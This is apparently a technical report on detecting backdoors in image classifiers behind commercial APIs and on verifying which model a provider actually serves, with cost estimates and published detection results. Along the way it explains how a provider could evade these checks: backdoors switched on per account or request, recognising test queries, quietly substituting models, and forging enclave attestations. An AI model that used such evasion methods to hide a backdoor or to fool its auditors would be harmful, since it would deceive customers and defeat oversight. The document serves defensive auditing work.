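These averages are very high, but they may not hold elsewhere. The new task was STL-10, a set of photos of animals and vehicles that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so the two are related. When the researchers used house numbers instead, the results for CIFAR-10 stayed almost perfect, but the AUROC for WaNet on traffic signs dropped to 0.500.

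BProm also did badly against a blended trigger at 5% poisoning, with an AUROC of 0.607, even though the backdoor succeeded 99.6% of the time. The AUROC was 0.933 at 10% poisoning and 1.000 at 20%. However, the paper's main CIFAR-10 test lists an AUROC of 1.000 for the blended attack at a poisoning rate of only 0.3%, with no explanation of why less poisoning would be easier to detect. For ImageNet, the paper's text gives an average AUROC of 0.9996, but its table gives 0.957.

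Huang and colleagues acknowledge that BProm struggles with all-to-all backdoors, in which the trigger sends each class to a different target, because the attacker has more control over the layout of the classes. They also say they don't know how an attacker would train a model specifically to avoid the distortion, so they tried low poisoning rates and correctly labelled poison images instead. An attacker who finds a more direct method could be better at evading BProm.

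### Queries and fees

The number of queries needed to search for a trigger depends mainly on the number of classes. DeBackdoor used 32 images and 10,000 steps, or 320,000 queries, for each class and each kind of trigger. AEVA tests every class against photos from all the others. With ten classes and 40 photos per class, that makes 10 × 9 × 40 = 3,600 combinations. Each combination takes 200 queries per step, so a single step takes 720,000 queries, and the search normally needs several steps.

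BProm's cost is harder to establish because Huang and colleagues don't state how many queries the third step sends to the suspect model. They suggest CMA-ES, a standard method that tries a group of candidate prompts, keeps the better ones and generates new candidates around them. The total number of queries is the candidates per round, times the images used to test each one, times the rounds. With 30 candidates, 100 images and 500 rounds, it would be 1.5 million, but these numbers are only a guess.

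The fees below assume a flat $1.50 per 1,000 images, which is Google's first paid rate for labels.

| Detector | Output it needs | Queries for a model with ten classes | Fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B3D | Scores | At least 1,000 per step | At least $1.50 per step |
| AEVA | Hard labels | At least 720,000 | At least $1,080 |
| MNTD | Scores | One small set, reused for every model | Very low |
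| Model X-ray | Hard labels | 200,000 | $300 |
| BProm | Scores | Not stated (1.5 million in the example) | $2,250 in the example |
| DeBackdoor | Scores | 3.2 million per kind of trigger | $4,800 per kind of trigger |

A company that relies on the service for important decisions could afford any of these tests. Time may be a bigger obstacle, because providers limit how fast each account can send requests. DeBackdoor needs about a minute per class on a local graphics card, but at ten queries a second, its search over ten classes would take 3.7 days. Model X-ray's maps would take five and a half hours at that rate. The provider could also update the model during a test, which would mix answers from two versions.

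### Why commercial services are harder to test

Nearly all the test models assign each image to exactly one class from a short, fixed list. A general labelling service can choose from thousands of labels and may give a photo several at once. With 5,000 labels, DeBackdoor would need 1.6 billion queries for each kind of trigger. These would cost $2.4 million at the same flat rate, and sending them at ten a second would take five years. The number of queries AEVA needs grows with the square of the number of classes, so a single step on 1,000 classes would take about eight billion.

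Model X-ray needs the same number of queries regardless of the number of labels. But its measure assumes that each point on the map has a single label, so the customer would have to decide how to handle an image that gets five labels or none.

Services that return scores often omit labels with low scores. This hinders detectors that need scores, because a search for a trigger begins when the target class's score is close to zero. If the service reports only scores of at least 50%, the tester can't see the small improvements that guide the search, and is in much the same position as with hard labels.

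Model X-ray could in principle run on a general model that replies in text, because a customer can ask the model to choose one word from a list, which gives a hard label. An image of 224 × 224 pixels is 64 tokens for Claude, so at Haiku 4.5's list prices, 200,000 images, each with a 50-token instruction and a five-token reply, would cost about $28. But the model may give different answers to the same image if the provider doesn't let the customer turn off random variation. It might also refuse to choose a word for the many points on the map that look like coloured noise. The published thresholds come from ordinary classifiers and wouldn't apply. The list of words in the instruction also affects the answers, so the customer's own wording could produce an odd map.

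Shadow models need training images that resemble the provider's. Dong and colleagues note that vendors withhold their training data for privacy reasons. The second-hand website could train a small filter on its own photos, but it would differ from the provider's filter in size, data and pre-training. BProm still worked when the suspect and shadow models were two different small networks, which is mildly encouraging, though the difference would be much larger with a commercial model built on a large pre-trained encoder.

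The provider's software may also change the test images or add a second filter after the model, which could distort the results. A provider that wanted to hide a backdoor could easily recognise 200,000 blends of the same few photos.

The website's filter is easier to test than most of these services because it has only two answers and the customer worries about only one of them. If the filter returns scores, one run of DeBackdoor can search for a patch that turns "block" into "allow". This would take 320,000 queries and cost $480. The website would need 32 explicit photos that the filter normally blocks, plus a fresh set to check any trigger the search finds. Searching for each additional kind of trigger would cost at most another $480, and less for warped or faint triggers, for which Popovic and colleagues needed only 1,000 steps.

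With hard labels, the website could try a modified version of Model X-ray that starts from three blocked photos. If the three included both blocked and allowed photos, their labels would cover the whole map, because the filter has only those two labels. The staff could then see how much of the map is labelled "allow". A large share might point to a backdoor, but it might equally mean that the filter allows anything it doesn't recognise. Many clean filters would treat a blurred mixture of three pictures that way.

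## Checking which model gave the answer

A clean result from any of these tests applies only to the model that answered at the time. The provider might replace it the next day, or an intermediary might have sent the test photos to a different model. A customer therefore has to check both that the service runs the promised model and that this model is clean. The methods below check only which model is running. A customer can use some of them alone, while others need signed statements or mathematical proofs from the provider.

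### Replaying the same photos

The simplest check is to save a fixed set of photos, send them to the service every week and compare the answers. Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019), in *Losing Confidence in Quality*, did this with the vision services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft over 11 months in 2018 and 2019. They sent 1,650 of their own photos and 5,000 from COCO, a public collection, about every eight days. One unnamed service changed its top label for 16.2% of their own photos and 5.9% of the COCO photos. When a top label stayed the same, its confidence score changed by at most about 0.00001, which they attributed to noise.

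Later updates changed much more. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compared three image-tagging services in October 2020 and February 2022. On COCO, fewer than 30% of the predictions from Everypixel, a smaller provider, stayed the same, and its accuracy fell by more than 20%. Microsoft's accuracy on the same photos rose by 10%. Accuracy can change much less than the answers do, because an update often fixes some mistakes and makes new ones. In the same study, IBM's speech service became 4% more accurate within a year, but 20.6% of its answers changed. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (2020) warns that confidence scores can also drift past the thresholds customers wrote into their software.

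A useful replay set can be small. If an update changes the labels of 1% of all photos, a customer who replays 500 photos has a 99.3% chance of seeing at least one label change. Sending 500 photos a week to Amazon's service costs $26 a year. Comparing scores as well as labels makes the check more sensitive, because even light retraining should change the scores by more than 0.00001.

A customer who gets only hard labels can check whether the model has changed by using photos on which it is nearly undecided. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models. They send random inputs three times each, with the model's randomness at its lowest setting, and keep the inputs that produce more than one answer. On these inputs two answers are almost tied, so a tiny change in the model can change which one it gives. They found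 such inputs for most of the 131 services they tested, and their method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that need the same access.

The idea should also work for images. The website could blend an allowed photo with a blocked one and search for the mixture at which the filter's label flips. Halving the range eight times locates that point to within 1/256, a difference that changes any colour value by less than one step. A hundred such searches would take 800 queries and cost 80 cents.

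Frequent checks cause false alarms if the service's answers vary at random. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) therefore uses e-values, a running measure of evidence that a tester can check after every round without increasing the overall error rate.

An alarm shows only that something changed, and legitimate changes are common. In the study by Chen and colleagues, more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset shifted. Rekognition's answers include a model version number, which helps to separate announced updates from silent ones, but the customer has to trust Amazon to report it correctly. Unchanged answers are also weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. It may already have had one when the customer first saved its answers, and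 a signature backdoor added later would not change any answer in the replay set.

### Comparing the service with a reference copy

Replaying old queries shows only whether a service's answers have changed. To check whether the service ever ran the promised model, the customer needs to compare its answers with those from a trusted copy, such as published weights or, for a reseller, the original provider's API.

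It is easy to check which model gave the answer when the model is an image classifier. If a provider claims to run FalconsAI's filter, the customer can download the filter, run a few hundred photos through both the downloaded copy and the provider's API, and compare the scores. Small differences may come from rounding, and larger ones from different resizing software. Photos that are already 224 × 224 pixels need no resizing, so the customer should also test some of those.

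Models that reply in free text are harder to compare because they may word the same answer differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question. They collect several replies to each prompt from the service and from the reference, and measure how similar two replies are by counting the positions where they have the same character. They then calculate

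- D = (average similarity within the reference's replies) + (average similarity within the service's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If both groups come from the same model, D is close to zero. If replies within each group have an average similarity of 0.6 but replies from different groups average only 0.5, then D = 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. To judge whether a value could be due to chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the replies into two random groups and count how often D is at least as large as the original value.

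With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test typically detected altered models 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. Those 11 providers did not necessarily cheat, because the test also reacts to rounded weights, hidden watermarks and faulty settings. However, some of the flagged services differed from the original as much as an entirely different model would.

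In one of their experiments, they trained a Llama model briefly on 1,000 examples of computer code and then tested it on encyclopedia text. The test detected the change more than half the time, even though the code was unrelated to the encyclopedia text. A provider who retrains a published model to add a backdoor might therefore change its ordinary answers enough to fail the test. An attacker who trains the model to keep those answers unchanged, as BadEncoder does with embeddings, would be harder to catch.

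Later tests cost less to run or better tolerate legitimate variation. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one reply per prompt from the service, and ranks it among about 100 replies from a local copy of the expected model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *KBF* (2026) compares resellers with official APIs. In a controlled trial, its test caught all 155 substitutions without a false alarm. It also found that 7 of 28 real reseller endpoints did not match the official model.

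Honest providers use different settings and hidden instructions, and a test that tolerates these differences may become worse at detecting a substituted model. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) reports that two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, never detected a provider sending 10% of 200 requests to another model once they were adjusted to accept honest variation. The company's own test first corrects for differences that affect all replies, then counts the replies that still look odd. It caught the main substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time and cost less than 16 cents in fees per audit. In one setting, however, it never detected an older version of the same model answering 10% of requests, even with 400 requests.

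A provider with a backdoor could divert far fewer requests than 10%. If it sends one request in 10,000 to a different model, 200 test requests have only a 2% chance of including one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also considers providers that recognise benchmark questions and answer them with the promised model. Publishing the test questions makes them easier to recognise, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out, but also lets other people repeat the test. Nearly all this work is on text, so the detection rates don't carry over to vision APIs.

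### Identifying the hidden encoder

When a provider builds its classifier on a published encoder, an outsider can often find out which one. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this and treats it as an attack, because knowing the encoder makes the service easier to copy or fool. A customer could use the same method to audit the service.

The tester starts with a list of candidate encoders and ten ordinary photos. For each candidate f and photo x, the tester creates five new images x′ that look like noise but have nearly the same embedding as the photo:

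- f(x′) ≈ f(x)

To make an artificial image x′, the tester starts with random pixels and adjusts them step by step to bring the image's embedding under f closer to that of a photo x. The tester then sends the photos and the artificial images to the service. If the service uses f, its task layers receive nearly the same numbers for x′ as for x and should give both the same label. With any other encoder, x′ is noise, and its label will usually differ from the photo's.

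A candidate's score is the share of its 50 artificial images that get the same label as their corresponding photos. The tester names a candidate only if its score is the only one more than 1.7 standard deviations above the average. On one service that classified everyday objects, the correct encoder scored 52% and the other five scored 2% or less.

Fu and colleagues built 18 classification services from six encoders and three tasks, and their method identified the encoder in 16. It named no encoder for the other two, which both read house numbers. It also identified, from seven candidates, the version of CLIP used in LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. When the team removed the correct encoder from the list for the six everyday-object services, the method named a wrong one in one case, although the paper's introduction states that this never happens.

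Some of the successes also rest on little evidence. For a service that recognised food, CLIP scored 2%, or one image out of 50, and the other candidates scored zero. The method still identified CLIP because its threshold depends on how far a score stands out from the rest, not on the score's size. With N candidates, this measure can be at most (N − 1)/√N, which is 2.04 for six candidates. For four it is only 1.5, which is too low for the method to name any of them. A customer who wants to check whether a service uses CLIP therefore needs to test at least four other encoders, and should also look at the raw scores.

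Creating the images takes about a million embedding queries per candidate, or $100 at ten cents per 1,000. That fee goes to whoever sells the candidate's embeddings. If the weights are public, the customer can create the images on their own computer and reuse them on other services. The audited service receives only the ten photos, plus 50 images per candidate. For six candidates, that is 310 queries, which cost 31 cents at Amazon's price.

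A customer who identified a published encoder this way could download its weights and scan them with DECREE. But the provider might be using an altered copy, and a copy poisoned with BadEncoder might well pass as the original. Fu's team tested the method only on clean encoders and on task layers added to frozen ones. The artificial images could fail if the provider resizes them, fully fine-tunes the encoder or adds a visual prompt. The method also can't identify a private encoder that isn't on the list, so it probably won't work on the largest vision services. Many providers forbid reverse engineering, so the customer should read the contract before trying this.

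### A signed statement from the hardware

Attestation replaces statistical guesses with evidence from the server. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A typical exchange works like this:

1. The server loads the program into the enclave. The processor computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program changes.
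2. The program loads the model's weights, computes their hash and adds it to the record. Alternatively, it contains the expected hash and refuses to run any other weights.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old statement.
4. The processor signs the fingerprints, the random number and a public encryption key that belongs to the enclave. It uses a secret key tied to the chip, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for that key.
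5. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with published ones.
6. The customer encrypts each photo with a key that only this enclave can use, and accepts only answers that come back through the same protected connection.

Without the last step, a provider could show a valid statement from one machine and answer from another.

The fingerprints must cover everything that can affect the answer, including the visual prompt, the resizing code and any filters around the model. If the program fetches prompts from ordinary storage without checking them, the provider could add SWARM's switch token without changing the encoder's fingerprint. A program that applies different rules to different accounts would also have a valid fingerprint, so someone has to read its code.

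A fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights, so a provider can publish one for a secret model. The customer then knows that the same model answers every request that goes through the enclave. To learn more about the model, the customer needs a trusted person who has inspected the weights that match the fingerprint.

How much an enclave slows a model depends on the hardware. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ViT-Large, a common vision transformer, on 2,048 images. This took 6.8 seconds on a graphics chip and 211 seconds inside an enclave on an ordinary processor. The enclave's 16 gigabytes of memory were too little for the larger models they wanted to train, but ample for running a filter with 344 megabytes of weights. Nvidia's data-centre chips have had a protected mode since the H100. Tests in 2025 found that it slowed language models on that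 chip by roughly 4% to 8%, which would hardly matter to a vision service. Jin's team says support on other accelerators is inconsistent.

The main weakness of attestation is that the provider owns the machine. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, for example by observing timing or memory use, and manufacturers have fixed many of these flaws with updates. Physical attacks are harder to fix. An attack called TEE.fail, demonstrated in October 2025, can extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD systems using a device that costs less than $1,000 and connects to the server's memory. An attacker with such a key can forge attestation statements, including ones that appear to cover an Nvidia chip. Chip makers generally exclude attacks of this kind from their security guarantees. Attestation therefore protects well against a dishonest intermediary or an insider without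 access to the building, but less well against a determined provider that runs its own data centre.

### A proof with every answer

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights w, a short value that hides them but ties the provider to them. For each photo x, it returns the answer y together with a proof of this statement:

- "I know weights w that match the commitment, and the model with these weights gives y for x."

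The customer's computer checks the proof without learning anything else about w. Faking a proof for an answer that w doesn't produce would require breaking the cryptography. If every answer comes with a valid proof, the provider can't use other weights for any request.

The difficulty is the time it takes to create a proof. The provider has to rewrite every multiplication in the network as an equation over whole numbers, and steps that are trivial for a normal computer, such as replacing negative values with zero, need many extra equations. These are some published times for one image:

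| System | Network | Time to create the proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| zkCNN (2021) | VGG-16, on small photos | 88 seconds |
| Kang and colleagues (2022) | MobileNet | 41 minutes |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | VGG-16, on small photos | 2.2 seconds |

Gao and colleagues cite the MobileNet figure as a reason such proofs were impractical for language models. The times are not directly comparable, because the VGG-16 tests used photos of 32 × 32 pixels and the hardware differed. Still, the time for VGG-16 fell by a factor of 40 in four years. At 2.2 seconds per photo, a single machine would need 25 days to create proofs for a million photos. Proofs for larger models still take far longer. Jin and colleagues cite proof times of up to 15 minutes for one token from a language model with 13 billion weights.

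A provider could cut the cost by proving only the answers that a customer disputes. The website might ask for a proof whenever its staff find an explicit photo that the filter allowed. The provider would need to be able to prove any past answer, so it would risk exposure each time it used a different model.

### Recording everything and checking a sample

Jin and colleagues propose AFTUNE, a system that combines enclaves with spot checks. The provider runs the model at full speed on ordinary hardware and leaves a record that the customer can audit later. AFTUNE covers both fine-tuning and everyday use, and the customer never receives the weights.

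Before signing any contract, the provider publishes a hash of its base model. The system divides the network into blocks of consecutive layers. For each photo, the provider saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer can then pick a block, and an enclave loads only that part of the model, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the record. Because each block's output is the next block's input, the separate checks combine into a check of the whole calculation. The system checks fine-tuning the same way, except that it also divides the training into groups of steps, and the customer supplies hashes of the training data.

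The provider has to send the hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will check. If it tampers with k blocks and the customer checks a random share s of all blocks, the chance of catching it is about

- 1 − (1 − s)^k

For 100 altered blocks out of 1,000 and a 1% sample, this comes to roughly 65%.

The costs for vision models are moderate. These are the figures for everyday use, where smaller blocks cost more:

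| Model | Normal time | Time with recording | Stored data per request | Time for a check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-Large | 212 ms | 241–266 ms | 1.1–3.0 MB | 4.5–5.4 s |
| DINOv2-Giant | 267 ms | 296–331 ms | 2.6–8.6 MB | 4.6–5.3 s |

A million requests to ViT-Large would leave at least a terabyte of records. Fine-tuning took 26% to 71% longer for ViT-Large and 25% to 83% longer for DINOv2-Giant. The provider must also calculate with 32-bit numbers. With the coarser 16-bit format that many services use to save time, rounding errors were large enough to hide a deliberate change to the model's internal numbers.

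Suppose the website sends a million photos, and the provider secretly uses an altered model for 100 of them. If the model has six blocks and the website checks one random block in 1% of its requests, it has a 63% chance of catching a provider that altered all six. If the provider altered only one block, the chance drops to 15%. The 10,000 checks would take about 14 hours of enclave time. The website can improve its chances by concentrating its checks on suspicious cases, such as photos that users have reported after the filter allowed them.

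AFTUNE can catch a provider that plants a backdoor after publishing the hash. When Jin and colleagues used two known methods to edit backdoors into four layers of a language model, the results from the affected blocks differed by far more than normal rounding error. AFTUNE can also catch poisoned training data. In a calculation for a language model whose provider had replaced 10% of the training examples, checking a random 20% of all blocks would catch the attack 36% of the time. Checking half as many blocks, all from those that receive the training data, would catch it 98% of the time, because every replaced example has to enter through those blocks.

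The system relies on the base model being trustworthy. Jin and colleagues argue that a provider can't prepare an attack on a particular customer before they have a contract. This is true of a tailor-made attack, but a provider could plant a general trigger in the base model and sell it to anyone later. It might also have adopted a poisoned encoder without knowing. In both cases, the published hash belongs to the backdoored model, so every later check confirms that the provider used that model correctly.

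### What a verified model changes

None of these methods detects a backdoor that is already in the committed weights, so an answer can pass every check and still be wrong. Replayed photos get the same answers as before, a reference copy gives matching answers because it has the same backdoor, the enclave signs the correct fingerprint, and the mathematical proof is valid.

Holding the provider to one model is still valuable, because it makes inspection worthwhile. An auditor with white-box access could scan the encoder, read the surrounding code and publish fingerprints of what they examined. Attestation or a proof would then show that the customer's answers come from the model the auditor inspected, so the provider could not show the auditor a clean copy and serve customers a different one. If the fingerprints cover the prompts and code, the provider also could not switch a backdoor on for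 one account or one hour. Any backdoor would have to stay in the inspected files, where the auditor might find it. Black-box tests of whole models also become more useful, because their results remain valid until the fingerprint changes.

Most of this is not yet on sale to a vision API customer:

| Method | Can a customer use it today? |
| --- | --- |
| Replaying photos | Yes, with any service, for about 50 cents per 500 photos |
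| Comparison with a reference | Yes, if the weights are public or an official API exists |
| Encoder inference | Yes, with Fu's published code, if the encoder is on the customer's list |
| Attestation | Not from the large dedicated vision services, as far as their public offers show |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | No; research systems only |
| AFTUNE | No; the code is public, but the provider would have to install it |

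Attestation is the closest to becoming an ordinary product. Google Cloud and AWS already rent machines with enclaves, and a few small companies, such as Tinfoil, sell access to openly published models that run inside enclaves. Some of these models accept images, so the website could use one to classify its photos and check the signed statement itself. However, this would be a general model, not the specialised filter the website buys now.

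## Screening and cleaning each image

A customer who can't verify the model can still try to protect individual decisions. They can screen each photo by sending altered copies of it to the API and looking for answers that suggest a trigger. Alternatively, they can use purification, altering each photo before sending it so that any trigger in it stops working. Screening requires extra queries, and purification usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

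### Sending altered copies

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), the earliest of these detectors, relies on the fact that most triggers work on any photo, so they should still work when the photo is blended with another. The paper demonstrates this with a network that read handwritten digits and labelled any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. When the researchers blended an ordinary 8 with other digits, the answers varied from blend to blend. When they added the square to the 8 and repeated the blends, the answer was 7 every time.

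To screen a photo, the customer blends it with a number of clean photos and gets the model's scores for all classes on each blend. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the scores for one blend, its entropy is

- H = −(y₁·log₂ y₁ + y₂·log₂ y₂ + …)

Entropy is low when one class gets nearly all of the score and high when the score is spread across several classes. Scores of 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.08, while scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.49. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blends and flags the photo if the average is unusually low. To set the threshold, the customer runs clean photos through the same procedure and picks, for instance, the value that would flag 1% of them.

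With 100 blends per image, STRIP caught every triggered image in the tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, at a threshold that flagged 0.5% of clean images. On digits with the square trigger, it missed 1.85% of triggered images at a threshold that flagged 1% of clean ones. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs.

STRIP has trouble with class-specific triggers, because blending can move a photo out of the classes the trigger works on. Gao and colleagues built a trigger for seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that triggered images still tended to have lower entropy. But they concede that a customer who has never seen a triggered image would struggle to use this difference.

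The second-hand website would also have to choose its blending photos carefully. If it blends a harmless upload with other harmless photos, a filter without a backdoor returns "allow" with high confidence every time, and STRIP raises a false alarm. The website would do better to blend each upload with photos that the filter blocks and count how many blends the filter allows. A trigger should keep that count high, while blends made from an ordinary photo should often be blocked because of the explicit photo in them. This version would also work with hard labels.

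SCALE-UP needs only hard labels and far fewer queries. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply every colour value in the image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cap the results at the maximum. The score is simple:

- S = (brightened copies that keep the original label) / (all brightened copies)

A high score suggests a trigger. Multiplying by 3 raises every colour value above 85 to the maximum of 255, and multiplying by 11 does the same to every value above 23. Most of an ordinary photo therefore turns white, and its label usually changes. A black-and-white square doesn't change, because black stays at 0 and white is already at 255.

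This doesn't explain why SCALE-UP also catches faint triggers. Guo and colleagues prove that, for a simplified type of model, a triggered image keeps the target label at any brightness as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. Attackers usually poison 10% of the images or less, so the proof is only a rough guide to real models, but the experiments support the idea. On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP's average AUROC across six attacks was 0.928, with 0.918 against the warping attack WaNet and 0.945 against ISSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image. STRIP's AUROC against the same two attacks was 0.475 and 0.498, no better than guessing.

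An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can train the model to label brightened triggered images correctly. This lowered SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.467, but it also left the backdoor so fragile that a little random noise made it fail much more often.

With five copies, the score can take only six values, so the customer has little room to adjust the threshold. Content filters pose a harder problem, because if the filter allows a nearly white image, every harmless photo keeps its "allow" label and gets the same top score as a triggered one. The website could check for this before relying on SCALE-UP by screening 100 trusted photos, which would take 600 queries and cost 60 cents.

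*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents TeCo, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to an image, such as noise and blur, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, TeCo records the lowest level at which the label changes, or 6 if it never does. The label of an ordinary photo tends to change at a similar level for every kind of corruption. A trigger may survive some kinds at every level but fail at the lowest level of others, so the recorded levels vary more for an image that contains one.

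The score is the standard deviation of these levels. If five corruptions change a clean photo's label at levels 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2, the photo scores 0.63. A triggered photo with levels 1, 6, 6, 1 and 6 scores 2.45. When no data is available for setting a threshold, Liu and colleagues suggest flagging any image that scores above 1.

TeCo's average AUROC was 0.94 across seven attacks, five datasets and several networks. It was 0.985 for the model closest to a commercial one, a large vision transformer that sorts photos into 200 ImageNet classes, and 0.68 in the worst case. With the fixed threshold of 1, however, TeCo classified only about 79% of images correctly. A detector with a high AUROC can still misclassify many images if its threshold is poorly chosen.

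Liu and colleagues also trained models to make triggered images respond to damage like clean ones. With one faint trigger on CIFAR-10, this cut TeCo's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.59, while the attack success rate fell only from 97% to 92% and accuracy from 93% to 90%. The same training had little effect on detection for traffic signs or CIFAR-100, where the AUROC stayed at 0.91.

The fees below assume Amazon's first price tier of $1 per 1,000 images and exclude the original query.

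| Detector | Output it needs | Extra queries per photo | Extra fee per 1,000 photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STRIP | Scores for all classes | 10 to 100 | $10 to $100 |
| SCALE-UP | Hard labels | 5 | $5 |
| TeCo | Hard labels | Up to 75 | Up to $75 |

SCALE-UP therefore multiplies the bill by six and TeCo by up to 76. TeCo can stop testing a corruption once the label changes, and Liu and colleagues found that it still worked well with fewer severity levels. With a single level, it would need 15 extra queries per image.

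The customer can send the copies at the same time, which can take much less time than sending them one by one. When Guo and colleagues processed all the copies together on their own hardware, SCALE-UP added about 5% to the normal time. For an API, the wait would depend more on the network and on how many requests per second the provider accepts.

### False alarms on a clean model

All of these AUROC figures come from models with a backdoor. Huang and colleagues, who developed the model-level detector BProm, also ran SCALE-UP and TeCo on clean models:

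| Trigger | SCALE-UP, backdoored model | SCALE-UP, clean model | TeCo, backdoored model | TeCo, clean model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small patch (BadNets) | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Blended picture | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.44 |

On a clean model, both detectors do no better than chance. The figures for backdoored models are mostly lower than those in the detectors' own papers. Guo and colleagues, for example, measured 0.97 for SCALE-UP against BadNets.

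A trigger does nothing on a clean model, so a detector has no working triggers to find there, but it still raises alarms, all of them false. Their number depends on the threshold. If the website sets the threshold by testing trusted photos on the service itself, so that 1% of them exceed it, a million clean uploads will produce about 10,000 false alarms whether or not the filter has a backdoor. If the website copies a threshold from a paper, the number could be far higher.

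Huang and colleagues recommend testing the whole model first, which avoids these alarms if the model turns out to be clean. This is sensible for a customer who worries about an inherited backdoor, but less helpful for one who distrusts the provider and fears it will switch models after the test.

### Screening a service that has a switch

Screening live uploads can catch a backdoor that was off when the model was tested in advance. A triggered upload gets past the filter only if the backdoor is on when the request arrives. If the website sends the altered copies at the same time and through the same account, a backdoor that is switched on by hour or by account will be on for the copies too.

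The published SWARM experiments don't show whether the detectors would succeed with the switch on, because Yang and colleagues ran the detectors with it off. SWARM's trigger changes each colour value by at most four steps out of 255, so brightening would erase it wherever the photo turns white. But SCALE-UP did well against ISSBA, whose trigger is also hard to see.

Live screening fails if the provider can switch the backdoor on for a single request. A server can easily recognise five brightened versions of a photo that has just arrived, and answer them with the backdoor off. Suppose the real request for an explicit photo returns "allow" and all the copies return "block". SCALE-UP gives the photo a score of zero because no copy kept its label, so the photo passes as clean. TeCo records a label change at level 1 for every corruption, so the standard deviation is zero and the photo passes again.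 STRIP's blends also get normal answers. A signature backdoor has the same effect without any switch, because every alteration destroys the signature.

The website could look for the opposite sign by sending each photo twice, once unchanged and once after very light recompression, and reviewing any photo whose answer jumps from a confident "allow" to a confident "block". This takes one extra query per photo and would expose both a signature and a switch that turns off for copies. It would miss an ordinary chequered square, which survives light recompression. A provider that recognises the second request can also repeat its false answer, and no query-based screening can overcome that.

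### Cleaning every photo instead

Purification doesn't rely on the provider's answers to test images. Let P be the cleaning step, and as before let f be the model, x an ordinary photo with the correct answer y, and T(x) the same photo with a trigger. The customer wants two things:

- f(P(x)) = y, so cleaning doesn't spoil ordinary photos
- f(P(T(x))) = y, so a triggered photo gets the right answer too

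Light cleaning can disable some triggers. Recompressing a photo ruins a cryptographic signature embedded in it, so backdoors triggered by such signatures are usually among the easiest to disable, even though they are the hardest to detect.

A patch or a blended picture needs stronger treatment. Heavy blurring or shrinking can weaken it, but also removes details the model needs. *Mask and Restore* (2023) describes a more selective method, BDMAE. It looks for the part of the image that contains the trigger, hides that part, and fills the gap with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images. The search uses the suspect model's answers, so every photo requires extra queries. In *BDFirewall* (2025), Li, Zhu and colleagues consider this too expensive for most customers.

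ZIP and SampDetox need no queries and use a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image step by step. ZIP removes the colours and blurs the photo to destroy the trigger, then uses the diffusion model to restore what is missing. SampDetox adds light noise to the whole image and strong noise to the areas that may contain a visible trigger, then removes the noise.

*BadToken* (2025) reports that cleaning images with ZIP weakened the backdoor in the open model LLaVA but did not eliminate it. Patch triggers in particular could survive. The most recent work on such methods is *SemPurify* (2026).

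### Three stages for three kinds of trigger

BDFirewall treats different kinds of trigger separately. Li and colleagues argue that one treatment can't work for all of them, because noise strong enough to destroy a patch would also ruin the rest of the photo. The customer trains most of BDFirewall's networks on clean photos similar to the ones they will send.

1. The first stage removes patches. A network marks the parts of the photo that belong together, and a second network fills in whatever is left over. To train them, Li and colleagues pasted random triangles, squares and circles onto clean photos, filled with plain colours, noise or mosaics.
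2. The second stage removes patterns that cover the whole image faintly, such as the Hello Kitty drawing. A network learns to treat the photo itself as noise and to recover only the pattern, which BDFirewall then subtracts.
3. The third stage deals with nearly invisible triggers. It adds a little noise to break them up and uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. ZIP takes 1,000 steps and SampDetox 140.

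The order of the stages matters because the diffusion model smooths the sharp edges that the first stage uses to recognise a patch. When Li and colleagues ran the third stage before the first, the success rate of attacks using a small patch rose from 2.4% to between 25% and 33%.

The system was tested on eleven published attacks. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10. The accuracy on clean images is for the model with the patch backdoor.

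| Measure | No cleaning | ZIP | SampDetox | BDFirewall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success, small patch | 95.0% | 81.1% | 14.1% | 2.4% |
| Attack success, blended picture | 99.9% | 29.3% | 54.3% | 4.0% |
| Attack success, slight warping | 89.7% | 32.2% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
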